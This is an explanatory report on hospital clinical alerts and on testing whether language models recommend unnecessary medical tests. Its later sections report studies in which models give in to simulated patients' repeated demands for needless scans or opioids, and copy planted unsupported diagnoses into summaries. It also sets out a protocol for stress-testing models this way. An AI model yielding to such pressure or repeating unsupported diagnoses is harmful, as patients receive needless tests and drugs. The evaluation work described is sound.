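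The second version may also give clinicians information they don't already have. In the patients it correctly flagged, the alert typically came early enough to act on, between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test, depending on the health system. However, Wong and colleagues caution that the live alerts may have prompted some of the orders used to define sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

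### Kidney-injury alerts

Randomised trials have measured how alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, affect patients. The condition occurs in about 15% of hospital patients and seldom causes symptoms at first, but a routine blood test reveals it. Doctors record it in fewer than half of cases, so an automatic alert seems an easy improvement.

These alerts are a particularly good test of the burden argument because they are almost always correct, so if they don't help, false positives can't be the reason. In Wilson's 2021 trial, only 11 of the 6,030 patients did not have kidney injury.

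| Trial | Patients | Content of the alert | Effect on care (alert v usual care) | Effect on patients (alert v usual care) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 2015 | 2,393 | Warning only | No clear change | No difference |
| Yale, 2021 | 6,030 | Warning and a link to suggested tests | Intravenous fluids: 38.4% v 34.8% | Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death: 21.3% v 20.9% |
| Yale, 2023 | 5,060 | Warning about particular drugs | Stopped such a drug: 61.1% v 55.9% | Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death: 23.1% v 25.3% |
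| Nanjing, 2024 | 2,208 | General advice by phone message | Intravenous fluids: 82.6% v 61.8% | No difference in kidney function |

The review *For Whom the Bell Tolls* summarises the Pennsylvania trial, which Wilson also led. None of the four trials showed a clear benefit in its main outcome.

The 2021 trial also found possible harm. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died within 14 days (59 deaths), compared with 8.6% in the usual-care group (33 deaths). Wilson and colleagues found that extra fluids, the type of clinician who received the alert and the number of other alerts did not explain the difference. They suggest that the alerts may have distracted staff from more important work or led them to do something unnecessary.

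Chance is a more plausible explanation than the p-value of 0.003 suggests. The researchers had planned to compare the hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. Subtracting the two hospitals from the totals gives a death rate at the other four of 7.9% with the alert and 9.0% without it. Anyone who takes the harm as proven also has some reason to believe that the alert reduced deaths at those four. Still, the ethics boards had waived patients' consent because they thought the alerts posed minimal risk, and the results make that assumption hard to defend.

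The 2023 alert was more specific. It appeared only when the patient was taking one of three kinds of drug that may affect the kidneys, and it prompted the doctor to consider stopping the drug. About one patient in 45 may have benefited, but chance could explain the difference in outcomes. The result looked better among patients on acid-reducing drugs, although stopping those drugs accounted for only about a tenth of the apparent effect. The alert could make little difference to the use of anti-inflammatory painkillers, because doctors stopped 79% of them without it.

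In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) sent a message to doctors' phones in Nanjing, advising them to improve the patient's circulation, stop unnecessary harmful drugs and adjust doses. Doctors responded with far more tests and treatment. The share of patients given urine tests rose from 13.0% to 36.2%, and the share given kidney ultrasounds rose from 0.6% to 5.3%. Patients did no better, so much of this extra care was probably of low value.

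Weaker studies reported more favourable results. Li and colleagues counted ten non-randomised studies of kidney alerts, seven of which reported better results for patients. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, but less worsening of kidney injury and more dialysis. A hospital that compares its results before and after installing an alert should therefore be cautious about crediting the alert with an improvement.

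### Decision support against unnecessary scans

Decision support that prevented unnecessary scans would reduce both radiologists' work and incidental findings. Jing and colleagues recommend tools based on the American College of Radiology's criteria for choosing scans. The MIDAS trial tested a European system derived from those criteria in 26 departments at three German university hospitals.

In *Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System for Imaging Requests* (Barkhausen, Dijk and colleagues, 2025), doctors selected a scan and the reason for it from lists. In half of the departments, the software then rated the choice from 1 to 9, with green for usually appropriate and red for usually not appropriate, and suggested alternatives.

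| Share of scored requests rated inappropriate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Departments that received advice | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Departments without advice | 6.3% | 5.2% |

The share fell by about one percentage point in both groups, so the advice made no detectable difference. Morton reports in *CDSS fails to reduce inappropriate imaging orders* that few doctors changed a request after a red rating, and that some who did chose a less appropriate test. Every department stopped using the system after the trial.

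One likely reason is that there were few inappropriate requests to prevent. Another is that the software often gave no advice. Kroencke and colleagues report that 48% of nearly 129,000 valid requests received no rating. The lists lacked common reasons for a scan, such as a check after surgery, and at first they had no ratings for monitoring a known cancer. If the share of requests without a rating was the same across departments, doctors filled in the form about 25 times for each inappropriate request that the software could have caught.

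Installing the system also took 26 months instead of the planned two, partly because of the pandemic and partly because the software suppliers were slow to make changes. A fourth hospital let doctors type the reason for a scan in their own words, and the software could rate only about 16% of the hospital's requests. Training did not solve this, and the researchers removed the system there.

Some doctors also found the advice pointless because they were following a fixed routine, such as a CT scan before a heart valve replacement. Departments in the comparison group had to use the longer form but received no advice, which Kroencke and colleagues call a "burden without benefit".

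The Danish medical journal Ugeskrift for Læger published a comment arguing that the result should lead to more usable systems and hospitals should not give up on decision support. This is reasonable, because software that could not rate half the requests was a poor test of what a complete system might do. But a hospital considering such a product should first check how many of its own requests the software can rate.

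### Minutes per patient helped

A hospital can estimate the burden of an alert in staff time:

Minutes per patient helped = minutes per alert ÷ (share of alerts that are correct × share of those patients whom staff are not already treating × share of those who benefit from earlier treatment)

Suppose a sepsis system raises 25 alerts in a 12-hour shift and one is correct, which is within the range Wong and colleagues found. A nurse takes four minutes to check each alert. One in five correctly flagged patients is still untreated, roughly as in the Michigan study, and earlier treatment prevents serious harm in one in ten of those. The four minutes and the one in ten are assumptions that a hospital should replace with its own figures.

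The alerts then take up 100 minutes per shift. For each patient helped, they take up 4 ÷ (0.04 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours. The table compares this design with two others.

| Design | Alerts per shift | Minutes per alert | Minutes per shift | Shifts per patient helped | Staff hours per patient helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupt for every alert | 25 | 4 | 100 | 50 | 83 |
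| No alert once treatment has begun | 15 | 4 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| A list that a nurse checks every few hours | 25 | 1 | 25 | 71 | 30 |

The second design hides alerts for patients who are already being treated for a suspected infection. If ten of the 25 alerts are of this kind, hiding them saves 40 minutes per shift and loses nothing, as long as the treatment is the right one. The third design, the list, takes the least time per patient helped. But if the delay reduces the share who benefit from 10% to 7%, the list would help 14 patients over 1,000 shifts, compared with 20 for each of the other two designs.

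Even 83 hours is only about two weeks of one nurse's working time. Most hospitals would consider that well spent if it prevented a death, so staff time alone is not a strong enough argument against the alert. The argument is much stronger when nobody knows whether earlier action helps. If no patients benefit, the alert wastes time however quickly staff can check it. The estimate also leaves out any harm to other patients when an alert interrupts their care.

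### Interrupt the clinician or add to a list

Interrupting a clinician makes sense when a condition can become dangerous within hours and prompt treatment works. Most incidental findings can wait. For example, a pop-up about a pancreatic cyst would distract a clinician who has no reason to deal with it that day.

A system can also use both methods. The American health system Ochsner, described in *Alert to Action*, sorted patients into four levels of sepsis risk and interrupted staff only for the two highest. It added a checklist with a timer to the patient record so staff could see which steps remained. Wong and colleagues suggest adding flagged patients to a watchlist, since four to eight alerts per case is more manageable when staff are deciding whom to watch during a hospital stay.

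Many hospitals mute repeated alerts, but this can hide important ones. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause after each alert, which greatly reduced the number of alerts, but only a small share of those remaining were correct. When Tuttle and colleagues tried the same pause, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger a false alert earlier, and the pause that follows can block the next alert just as sepsis begins. A sensible compromise would be to allow an alert during the pause if the score rises sharply. A hospital could test that rule in a silent trial.

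Ranking patients by urgency helps staff decide whom to see first, but a raw score can mislead them. The cutoff score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system Wong studied and 37 at another. A nurse who moved between the two could misjudge a score of 25. Showing the locally measured risk, such as "about 1 in 5 patients like this develop sepsis", would avoid the problem.

### Choose who receives the flag and what it recommends

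In the 2021 Yale trial, the pop-up appeared to anyone who opened the patient's record and had authority to order tests or treatment. A typical patient's alert reached seven clinicians. Each kept seeing it unless they clicked to agree or disagree, which muted it for 48 hours for that person only. With so many recipients, each may assume someone else is dealing with the problem. The alert did not go to nurses or pharmacists, who Wilson and colleagues thought might have made particularly good use of it.

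It is usually better to send flags to one named person who can check them and pass on the important ones. For sepsis alerts, that person could be a bedside nurse. For pancreatic alerts, it could be a specialist, as in Ningbo, though specialists have to find time for the reviews.

Flags should also recommend a next step that suits the patient. The Nanjing message gave everyone the same advice and mostly produced more tests. The 2023 Yale alert pointed to a particular drug and had somewhat more encouraging results. The EAGLE trial is a better model because its email recommended one harmless test that could confirm or rule out a weak heart.

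Sometimes the best recommendation is to do nothing. If a report mentions a simple kidney cyst without comment, the next doctor has to work out whether to order a scan. Adding "Benign cyst, no follow-up needed" answers that question. Wilson and colleagues suspect that alerts can push clinicians into unnecessary action, partly from fear of liability, and an explicit recommendation to do nothing would give them some protection. But the system should hide findings that never need action, because even a reassuring sentence takes time to read and may worry a patient who sees it.

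### Show the result before or after the clinician looks

Clinicians who see the AI's result first can go straight to the suspicious area, but they may stop searching too soon or defer to a wrong flag. If they examine the image before seeing the result, they form their own opinion, but they may have to look again afterward. MASAI's radiologists looked at the images first, which may have made it easier for them to dismiss the AI's warnings.

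Another option is for the software to alert the clinician only when its result differs from theirs. PRAIM's "safety net" worked this way, and it interrupted the reading of fewer than one in 100 examinations. Neither study compared different orders of reading, but this design clearly saves attention, because radiologists who have already noticed the problem never see the alert.

Advice that arrives late may have less influence on which tests doctors order. In MIDAS, the hospitals' software required doctors to choose a scan before giving the reason for it, so they had already made up their minds when the rating appeared. Kroencke and colleagues cite experience from an American programme suggesting that generalists may prefer to start from the patient's symptoms, while specialists prefer to start from the scan. A hospital could therefore advise generalists earlier and advise specialists only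 if their choice is clearly unsuitable.

### Keep or discard rejected findings

When a clinician rejects a flag, the hospital has to decide whether to keep the flag in the patient's record and whether the patient can see it. In a 2023 ACR Bulletin article, Nabile Safdar, Elizabeth Krupinski and Alina Galaria describe a discussion of these questions among radiology leaders and AI experts at Emory University. The American College of Radiology publishes the Bulletin, but the article is not the college's official policy.

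The Emory group mostly agreed that when AI finds something unexpected during a patient's care, a doctor should review it and report it if necessary, just as if a radiologist had noticed it. They did not agree on whether to store findings that the radiologist considers wrong, or on whether to show them to patients. One precedent is older detection software for mammograms, where radiologists dismiss many of the software's marks and do not mention them in their reports.

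It seems better to keep flags the radiologist has rejected out of the hospital's online portal by default. At setting B, showing them would warn 1,485 people a year about a disease they don't have. Many would ask for another test, and the radiologist's review would have spared them very little. The main argument for showing patients everything is openness, and a rejected flag occasionally turns out to be right, so patients who ask should be able to learn what the software found.

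The hospital should keep the flags, because it needs them to measure its false-alarm rate and to learn from missed cases. It can store them in a separate log with the clinician's reason for rejecting each one. Recording a reason takes only a few seconds if the software offers a short list. The log could become evidence in a lawsuit, so the hospital should write down its policy on what to keep before the system goes live, not after a patient has been harmed.

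The Emory group took a different view of AI that searches thousands of old scans for research or quality checks. Reviewing every finding and contacting every patient may be impractical, especially if the scans are years old or the software is still experimental. The group suggests considering the software's accuracy, the condition it looks for, the staff available and whether the patients are still easy to reach. The NOTIFY-1 trial of coronary calcium suggests that contacting patients can be worthwhile when the finding has a cheap treatment.

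## Test whether a language model recommends too many tests

Most of the systems described so far analyse an existing scan, recording or blood result. A large language model (LLM) can affect care earlier, when a doctor describes a patient and asks which tests to order.

Two studies reported in October 2026 seem to disagree on whether LLMs recommend too many tests, but both are probably right, because the researchers gave the models different tasks. In one, leading models advised against unneeded care about 95% of the time. In the other, models proposed tests costing two and a half times as much as those the doctors had ordered.

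### How a model could produce excess tests

Suppose a family doctor tells an LLM about a 34-year-old woman who has felt tired for two months. A thorough answer lists anaemia, an underactive thyroid, diabetes, kidney disease, coeliac disease, sleep apnoea and depression. There are blood tests for the first five, so the model suggests all five tests. The doctor, who knows that the woman has a new baby, might have ordered one test or none and seen her again in a month.

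Training could encourage language models to recommend too many tests. People who grade medical answers are likely to mark down an answer that omits a serious disease, but they may overlook a needless blood test. Models also learn from published case reports, which over-represent patients who were diagnosed by an unusual test.

This is only a hypothesis, and the opposite is also plausible because LLMs have learned from decades of articles about overuse. These include lists from the Choosing Wisely campaign, in which medical societies name tests and treatments that doctors should usually avoid. If the hypothesis is right, models should add unneeded tests much more often than they omit needed ones, and the excess should be largest when a doctor would order nothing.

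### Scenarios with a published answer

Swan (2026), in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*, describes the Annals of Internal Medicine study behind the 95% figure. Researchers from Ben-Gurion University and the Israeli health organisation Clalit gave six leading models hundreds of scenarios drawn from Choosing Wisely recommendations. The models advised against unneeded care in 94.6% of cases and wrongly advised against necessary care in 0.6%.

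The models did much worse on two tests. They recommended an unneeded electrocardiogram in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients, and an unneeded thyroid ultrasound in 42.8% of cases involving small nodules that doctors had found by chance. The thyroid result is worrying because screening in South Korea led to widespread overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer. According to Xie (2026), 90 to 95% of thyroid nodules are benign.

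Dean Ariel, one of the researchers, told Swan that the models make mistakes mainly on questions where doctors themselves hesitate. A good average can therefore hide poor advice on the questions a doctor is most likely to ask. On identical cases, the share of responses recommending unnecessary tests ranged from below 10% to 80%, depending on the model.

The two overall error rates support the first prediction, since the models recommended unneeded care about nine times as often as they rejected needed care. These rates correspond to a sensitivity of 99.4% for needed care and a specificity of 94.6%. If a model with those rates considered 1,000 possible tests, of which 50 were needed, it would recommend about 50 needed tests and 51 unneeded ones. About half of its recommendations would therefore be unnecessary, despite the 95% score.

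Doctors also order plenty of low-value care. HealthDay's *greater physician knowledge linked to lower use of low value services* (2026) describes a study of 7,089 American internists and 898,365 of their older patients. Even among patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on a knowledge test, about 31% received at least one of 25 low-value services in a year. This yearly rate can't be compared directly with a rate per scenario, but it does mean a hospital should judge an LLM against its own doctors' orders as well as guidelines.

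### Complete care plans

TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports the less favourable result, from a study in NEJM AI. Researchers gave 20 general-purpose LLMs 200 notes from clinics and emergency departments and asked for a care plan for each patient. They then priced the models' and doctors' plans at American Medicare rates. The middle row below is the total minus the cost of tests.

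| Average cost per visit | Doctors | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | $71 | $176 |
| Everything else, such as drugs and referrals | $26 | $138 |
| All recommended care | $97 | $314 |

The excess tests were concentrated among the 133 patients (66.5%) for whom doctors had ordered none, which is consistent with the second prediction. Depending on the model, the LLMs added tests for 45% to 79% of these patients, or about 60 to 105 people.

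The most common additions were routine blood tests, such as a blood count, thyroid and cholesterol tests, and a metabolic panel. These are cheap and safe, but they produce incidental findings too. A comprehensive metabolic panel has 14 measurements, and laboratories usually set each normal range to include 95% of healthy people. If the measurements were independent, a healthy person would have a 51% chance of at least one abnormal result. Doctors ignore many slight abnormalities, but some lead to repeat tests.

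The comparison probably exaggerates the excess, because a doctor who has examined a patient may have ruled out several diseases without writing that down, and the note may omit some of the doctor's orders. The researchers also acknowledge that nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed guidelines and included something the doctor had omitted, though about four in five did not offer this benefit.

Telling the models to be careful with money, or extremely unwilling to spend it, reduced the cost of their plans but didn't eliminate all of the excess. A cost-conscious instruction is worth trying, but the hospital has to check that the model doesn't drop needed tests along with unnecessary ones.

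The different tasks probably explain most of the gap between the two studies. A published recommendation gives the answer in a Choosing Wisely scenario, but a model writing a care plan must choose among hundreds of tests. Small error rates also accumulate across tests. If a model considers ten unneeded tests for each patient and has an independent 5.4% chance of suggesting each one, 43% of patients will get at least one unneeded suggestion.

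### Models err in different directions

A small German study shows how much excess testing advice can depend on the model. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026), specialists discussed 17 cancer patients as usual and then read advice from two small LLMs running on an ordinary laptop. One model, gpt-oss-20b, repeatedly suggested PET-CT, a scan that detects tissue consuming unusually large amounts of sugar. It mentioned the scan for eight patients and made further steps conditional on it for another five. Only one of the 17 had already had a PET-CT, and the specialists recommended it for one more.

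For seven patients, gpt-oss-20b suggested more examinations instead of giving a clear treatment recommendation. Buhr and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards reducing uncertainty and protecting patients. They did not test that explanation, and the other model, gemma-3-12b, considered PET-CT for only three patients.

Gemma-3-12b recommended fewer scans, but the specialists marked its advice as potentially hazardous in 27% of their ratings, compared with 17% for gpt-oss-20b. Yet gemma-3-12b also flagged that nobody had followed up an incidental finding on one patient's CT scan, and the specialists changed their recommendation. Both models are much weaker than today's best, so the study is more useful as a warning that models differ than as a measure of how good they are.

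Referrals to specialists provide stronger evidence that language models don't all tend to do too much. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on real primary-care records, with an LLM playing the patient. Kimi K2.6 referred 71.8% of the patients whom a family doctor could have treated, and still missed 40.3% of those who needed a specialist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 referred only 13.4% of those a family doctor could have treated, but missed 77.1% of those who needed a specialist. Such a high miss rate would be unlikely in a leading model if training always penalised omissions more than additions.

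Questions about preventive care are a poor test of whether a model recommends too much unless researchers separate that error from others. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) tested 35 models with questions covering all 142 recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises American doctors on prevention. The best model in 2025 agreed with 67% of the recommendations. The best in 2026 agreed with 88%, or 96% when prompted to reason step by step.

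Most disagreements arose because the models avoided a definite answer, so the overall score is a poor measure of excess testing. A hospital would learn more by counting how often a model recommends each of the 22 services that the task force recommends against, such as thyroid cancer screening in adults without symptoms. It could do the same for the 58 recommendations where the task force found too little evidence to decide.

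### Patients who press for a scan

The Annals study did not test what happens when a patient insists. Ariel told גואטה (2026), in *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?*, that models have become much better at holding their position when they detect a possible danger, but that people can eventually persuade them.

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models available in October 2025. Each model played an emergency doctor instructed to follow the relevant guideline. Another LLM played a patient who spent ten turns asking for unneeded care, whatever the doctor replied. In one of three scenarios, a 30-year-old with a two-day migraine and no warning signs wanted a head CT scan. In the other two, patients wanted antibiotics for a viral sinus infection and opioids for a strained back.

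Three LLMs judged whether the doctor had given in. On a sample of 95 conversations, their verdicts agreed almost perfectly with those of two human clinicians. The table shows the overall results and the results for six of the models.

| Share of conversations in which the model gave in | Opioids | Antibiotics | CT scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 models | 27% | 38% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
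| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 60% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 32% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The GPT-5 result matters most for overuse, because the model refused dangerous drugs every time but still agreed to half of the unneeded scans. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because the harms of opioids are vivid and common in the training text, while those of a needless scan are delayed and hard to see. The experiment can't confirm this explanation.

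The patient's tactics made little difference. Some simulated patients said they feared a brain tumour, while others cited studies or described friends who had got the scan, but the overall success rates of the five tactics ranged only from 35% to 39%. A hospital can therefore test a model with just one or two tactics and cover more medical scenarios.

These rates probably overstate what would happen in ordinary visits, since many real patients would accept an explanation before the tenth turn. The rate for each model and scenario also comes from only 25 conversations, so GPT-5's 52% could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 70%. More seriously, none of the three patients needed what they asked for, so a model that refused every request would have scored perfectly, even though it would be dangerous in practice.

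All 19 models are more than a year old, but newer models were not consistently better within the study. Across the three scenarios, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave in 64% of the time, GPT-4.1 nano 9% and the later GPT-5 mini 47%. So a hospital should test the exact version it plans to use. If only doctors will use the system, the test should have a doctor repeat the patient's demands.

### Unsupported diagnoses in AI-written notes

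LLMs also write medical notes that other LLMs then read, so a model can cause unnecessary tests even if nobody asks it for advice. Suppose a doctor writes "local recurrence unlikely" because a patient keeps asking whether her cancer has returned. A model that summarises the note might list recurrence as a possibility doctors are considering, and the next doctor might order a scan to rule it out.

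Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, use the term "diagnostic overcall" for when AI records a possible diagnosis that the evidence does not support and a clinician would have left out. They tested whether such diagnoses spread, using the records of 300 hospital admissions from before LLMs existed. One LLM rephrased a passage in each record, then produced a second version that also mentioned an unsupported diagnosis as a possibility. Another LLM summarised the hospital stay from each version. The two versions differed only in the added diagnosis, so if it appeared only in the summary of the second version, the summarising LLM had picked it up from there.

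The main model repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of summaries when that diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main disease, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The summaries nearly always described the diagnosis as possible instead of confirmed, but even a possible diagnosis is enough to prompt a test. Standard quality scores barely changed, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would not notice the repeated diagnoses.

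A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 of the cases and judged that 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. The model had repeated seven of those, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to cause an unnecessary work-up or change the patient's care. These numbers are very small, and because the researchers added the diagnoses themselves, the study doesn't measure how often AI-written notes contain unsupported diagnoses.

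A hospital can measure that rate by having clinicians review a sample of its notes. If 4% of admissions had an unsupported diagnosis in their notes and a quarter of those reached the summary, a hospital with 20,000 discharges a year would produce about 200 affected summaries. As a safeguard, the hospital could have the software link every possible diagnosis to the clinician's entry that first raised it, and omit any without a link.

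### AI Consult in Kenya

AI Consult, Penda Health's LLM tool, reviews the patient's record during visits at the company's clinics in Kenya and shows the clinician a green, yellow or red light. Green means it has found no problem, yellow means it has advice the clinician may choose to read, and red means a possible safety problem the clinician must look at. Most doctors would find this less tiring than a full list of suggestions for every patient, and the green light lets the model make no suggestions.

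*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. These results from real patients are encouraging, but error rates don't show whether clinicians ordered more tests. Reviewers may also notice a missing test more readily than an unnecessary one. In clinics that test too little, more testing could be part of the benefit.

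### Score models on the cost of their tests

Rewarding a model only for correct diagnoses encourages it to order more tests. Microsoft's sequential diagnosis benchmark measures the cost of the tests as well as diagnostic accuracy. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine were converted into exercises that begin with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or model asks questions and orders tests one step at a time, then gives a diagnosis. A separate LLM holds the full case and reveals only what they ask for.

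Nori and colleagues also built an orchestrator, software that makes one LLM play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one chooses tests that would best distinguish between them, one looks for evidence against the leading idea, one objects to expensive tests that would add little, and one checks the panel's work. In the version with a budget, the panel sees a test's estimated price before the order goes through and can cancel it.

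| | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 generalist doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 79% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the orchestrator and a budget | 80% | about $2,400 |
| o3 with the orchestrator, no budget | 82% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several panels combined | 86% | $7,184 |

The better models generally ordered more tests when used alone. Nori and colleagues think this is because those models considered more possible diagnoses, which supports part of the hypothesis about how excess arises. But the orchestrator cut the cost of o3's tests by more than two-thirds without lowering its accuracy, so a model can be accurate without high testing costs.

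In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in total, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel first asked whether the patient had swallowed any hand sanitiser. The patient admitted it, and a confirmatory blood test brought the total to $795.

The comparison with doctors is unfair in several ways. The doctors were generalists working on cases that would normally go to specialists, they could not look anything up, and they saw only the 56 most recent cases. A bigger weakness of the benchmark as a measure of overuse is that every patient has a disease worth finding. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives. When a model ordered a test that was not in the original case, the second LLM made up a result consistent with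 the rest of the case. An unnecessary scan therefore added to the cost but seldom turned up the kind of harmless nodule that might lead to a cascade of follow-up tests in a real patient.

### Choose tests that could change the decision

The panel's test chooser follows an old idea, that a doctor should pick the test expected to remove the most uncertainty. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. For a disease with probability q, it is:

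Uncertainty = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

If a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, the diagnosis has one bit of uncertainty. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would change the probability to 90% or 10%, reducing the uncertainty by 0.53 bits to 0.47. If the probability were only 2%, the same test would remove about 0.05 bits on average. The test therefore provides about eleven times as much information per dollar at 50% as at 2%. A model that suggests one test for every disease on its list does not account for this difference.

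A test can also reduce uncertainty without affecting what the doctor does. Suppose the doctor would treat the disease at any probability above 20%. In the second patient, a positive result raises the probability from 2% to 15.5%, which is still too low to treat. Unless the doctor plans a further test, neither result would change the treatment, so there is no reason to order the test. Ordering only tests that could change what the doctor does is a stricter rule than choosing by information alone, and it would stop many low-yield tests.

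Hospitals can't yet assume that an LLM will apply such a rule when told to. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify 768 women as having a high or low risk of diabetes. The prompts used three wordings to state how many times worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse. A model should have classified more women as high risk as the stated harm of a missed case grew, and fewer as the stated harm of a false alarm grew. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording passed the tests for this. The responses depended mostly on the size of the number, not on which error it described.

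The four models are old and fairly small, so newer ones may do better. Still, a safer design would have the LLM propose diagnoses and tests while ordinary software does the arithmetic, using published accuracy figures and the hospital's own treatment threshold. Doctors could then see why the system rejected a test.

### A test protocol for a hospital

A hospital can run most of the following protocol on past records within a few weeks:

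1. Collect about 200 visits from the departments that will use the system, and remove each doctor's plan from the notes. Include many patients who needed no tests and some for whom a test proved essential.
2. Ask three doctors to label possible tests for each patient as needed, optional or unneeded before they see any model's answer. Keep the original doctors' orders for comparison.
3. Give each case to the model five times, first asking "What would you do next?" and then, in a separate conversation, asking about specific tests. Record the number, type and cost of the tests it suggests.
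4. Repeat the open question with an instruction to avoid low-value tests, and count the needed tests that disappear as well as the unneeded ones.
5. Run ten-turn conversations in which a patient or doctor presses for an unneeded scan. Match each one with a patient who needs the scan but doesn't want it.
6. Add unsupported diagnoses to a sample of notes and count how many reach the model's summaries or lead it to suggest a test.

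The comparison needs the doctors' original orders. In *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* (Gökçay Canpolat, Baş Aksu and colleagues, 2026), three specialists rated how efficiently three LLMs investigated high blood pressure. The models scored similarly, but without doctors' plans for the same cases, readers can't tell whether all three ordered too many tests.

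The results might look like this for 200 visits in which patients needed 100 tests in total:

| | Doctors | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed tests ordered or suggested | 90 | 95 | 99 |
| Unneeded tests ordered or suggested | 40 | 60 | 180 |

Model X adds 4 unneeded tests for each needed one that the doctors missed. Choosing model Y over model X would add 30 unneeded tests for each additional needed one. That ratio might be acceptable for a cheap blood test that could reveal a dangerous condition, but not for CT scans, so the committee should calculate it separately for each type of test. It should set the acceptable ratios before it sees the results.

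A model that passes still needs a trial with real visits, because doctors may ignore its unneeded suggestions or follow them more often than expected. The hospital could randomly give some clinicians access to the system and compare the share of visits with at least one test. Detecting a rise of five percentage points from 33.5%, the share in the NEJM AI sample, would take about 1,450 visits in each group if every visit were independent.

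Visits to the same clinician resemble each other, so the trial would have to be larger. If each clinician had 50 visits and differences between clinicians accounted for 5% of the variation in testing, the trial would need about 5,000 visits in each group. The hospital should also record which extra tests changed a patient's treatment, since more testing could be an improvement in a department that had been testing too little.

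## Plan the follow-up and watch what happens after launch

Each finding a system reports creates work for someone. Before launch, a hospital can estimate how many follow-up tests the findings will require, decide who will do them, and choose which findings not to pursue.

### One lung nodule, step by step

In the earlier example, a man's abdominal CT scan showed a small nodule in his lung. The Fleischner Society, an international group of chest specialists, publishes widely used rules for such nodules. If his is solid and 7 millimetres across, the society advises a repeat CT scan after 6 to 12 months and, for many patients, another at 18 to 24 months. It puts the average chance of cancer at roughly 0.5 to 2%.

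The table follows 1,000 patients with nodules like his, of whom 10 (1%) have cancer. The prices and the number of patients at each step are round assumptions, which a hospital should replace with its own figures.

| Step | Patients | With cancer | Price each | Total | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat CT at 6 to 12 months | 1,000 | 10 | $200 | $200,000 | Radiation, worry |
| CT at 18 to 24 months, if the nodule has not grown | 950 | 1 | $200 | $190,000 | Radiation, worry |
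| PET-CT, if it has grown | 60 | 10 | $1,500 | $90,000 | More radiation |
| Needle biopsy | 30 | 10 | $2,000 | $60,000 | Collapsed lung in about 15% |
| Surgery | 14 | 10 | $25,000 | $350,000 | Death in about 1% |

The estimate of biopsy risk comes from American hospital records that Wiener, Schwartz and colleagues analysed in 2011. About 7% of patients also needed a tube to drain air from the chest. At these rates, 30 biopsies would cause four or five collapsed lungs, and two patients would need a tube.

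The whole cascade costs $890,000 in total, with 195 repeat CT scans for each cancer found. Four people have surgery for a harmless nodule. If two of the ten cancers would never have caused harm, the cost is about $111,000 for each of the other eight, and earlier surgery will cure only some of those.

Repeat CT scans are the cheapest step per patient but the largest part of the total cost, because every patient in follow-up has them. A hospital therefore saves the most by deciding which patients don't need one. Suppose the software also flags 1,000 nodules smaller than 6 millimetres, three of which are cancers. Following them in the same way would cost about $130,000 per cancer in repeat CT scans alone.

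### What doctors say about cascades

Real cascades are less orderly than those in the table. Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019), in *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, asked American internists about cascades in their own practice. They emailed 991 doctors on a standing panel of the American College of Physicians, and 376 eligible doctors completed the survey, a response rate of 44.7%. The researchers weighted the answers to match the college's membership.

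Almost all the doctors (99.4%) had seen an incidental finding set off a cascade. About 91% had seen at least one cascade uncover something important and treatable, and 94% had seen at least one that did not. More doctors saw fruitless cascades at least monthly (31%) than useful ones (15%).

| Harm from cascades | Share of doctors reporting it |
|---|---|
| Any harm to patients | 86.7% |
| Psychological harm | 68.4% |
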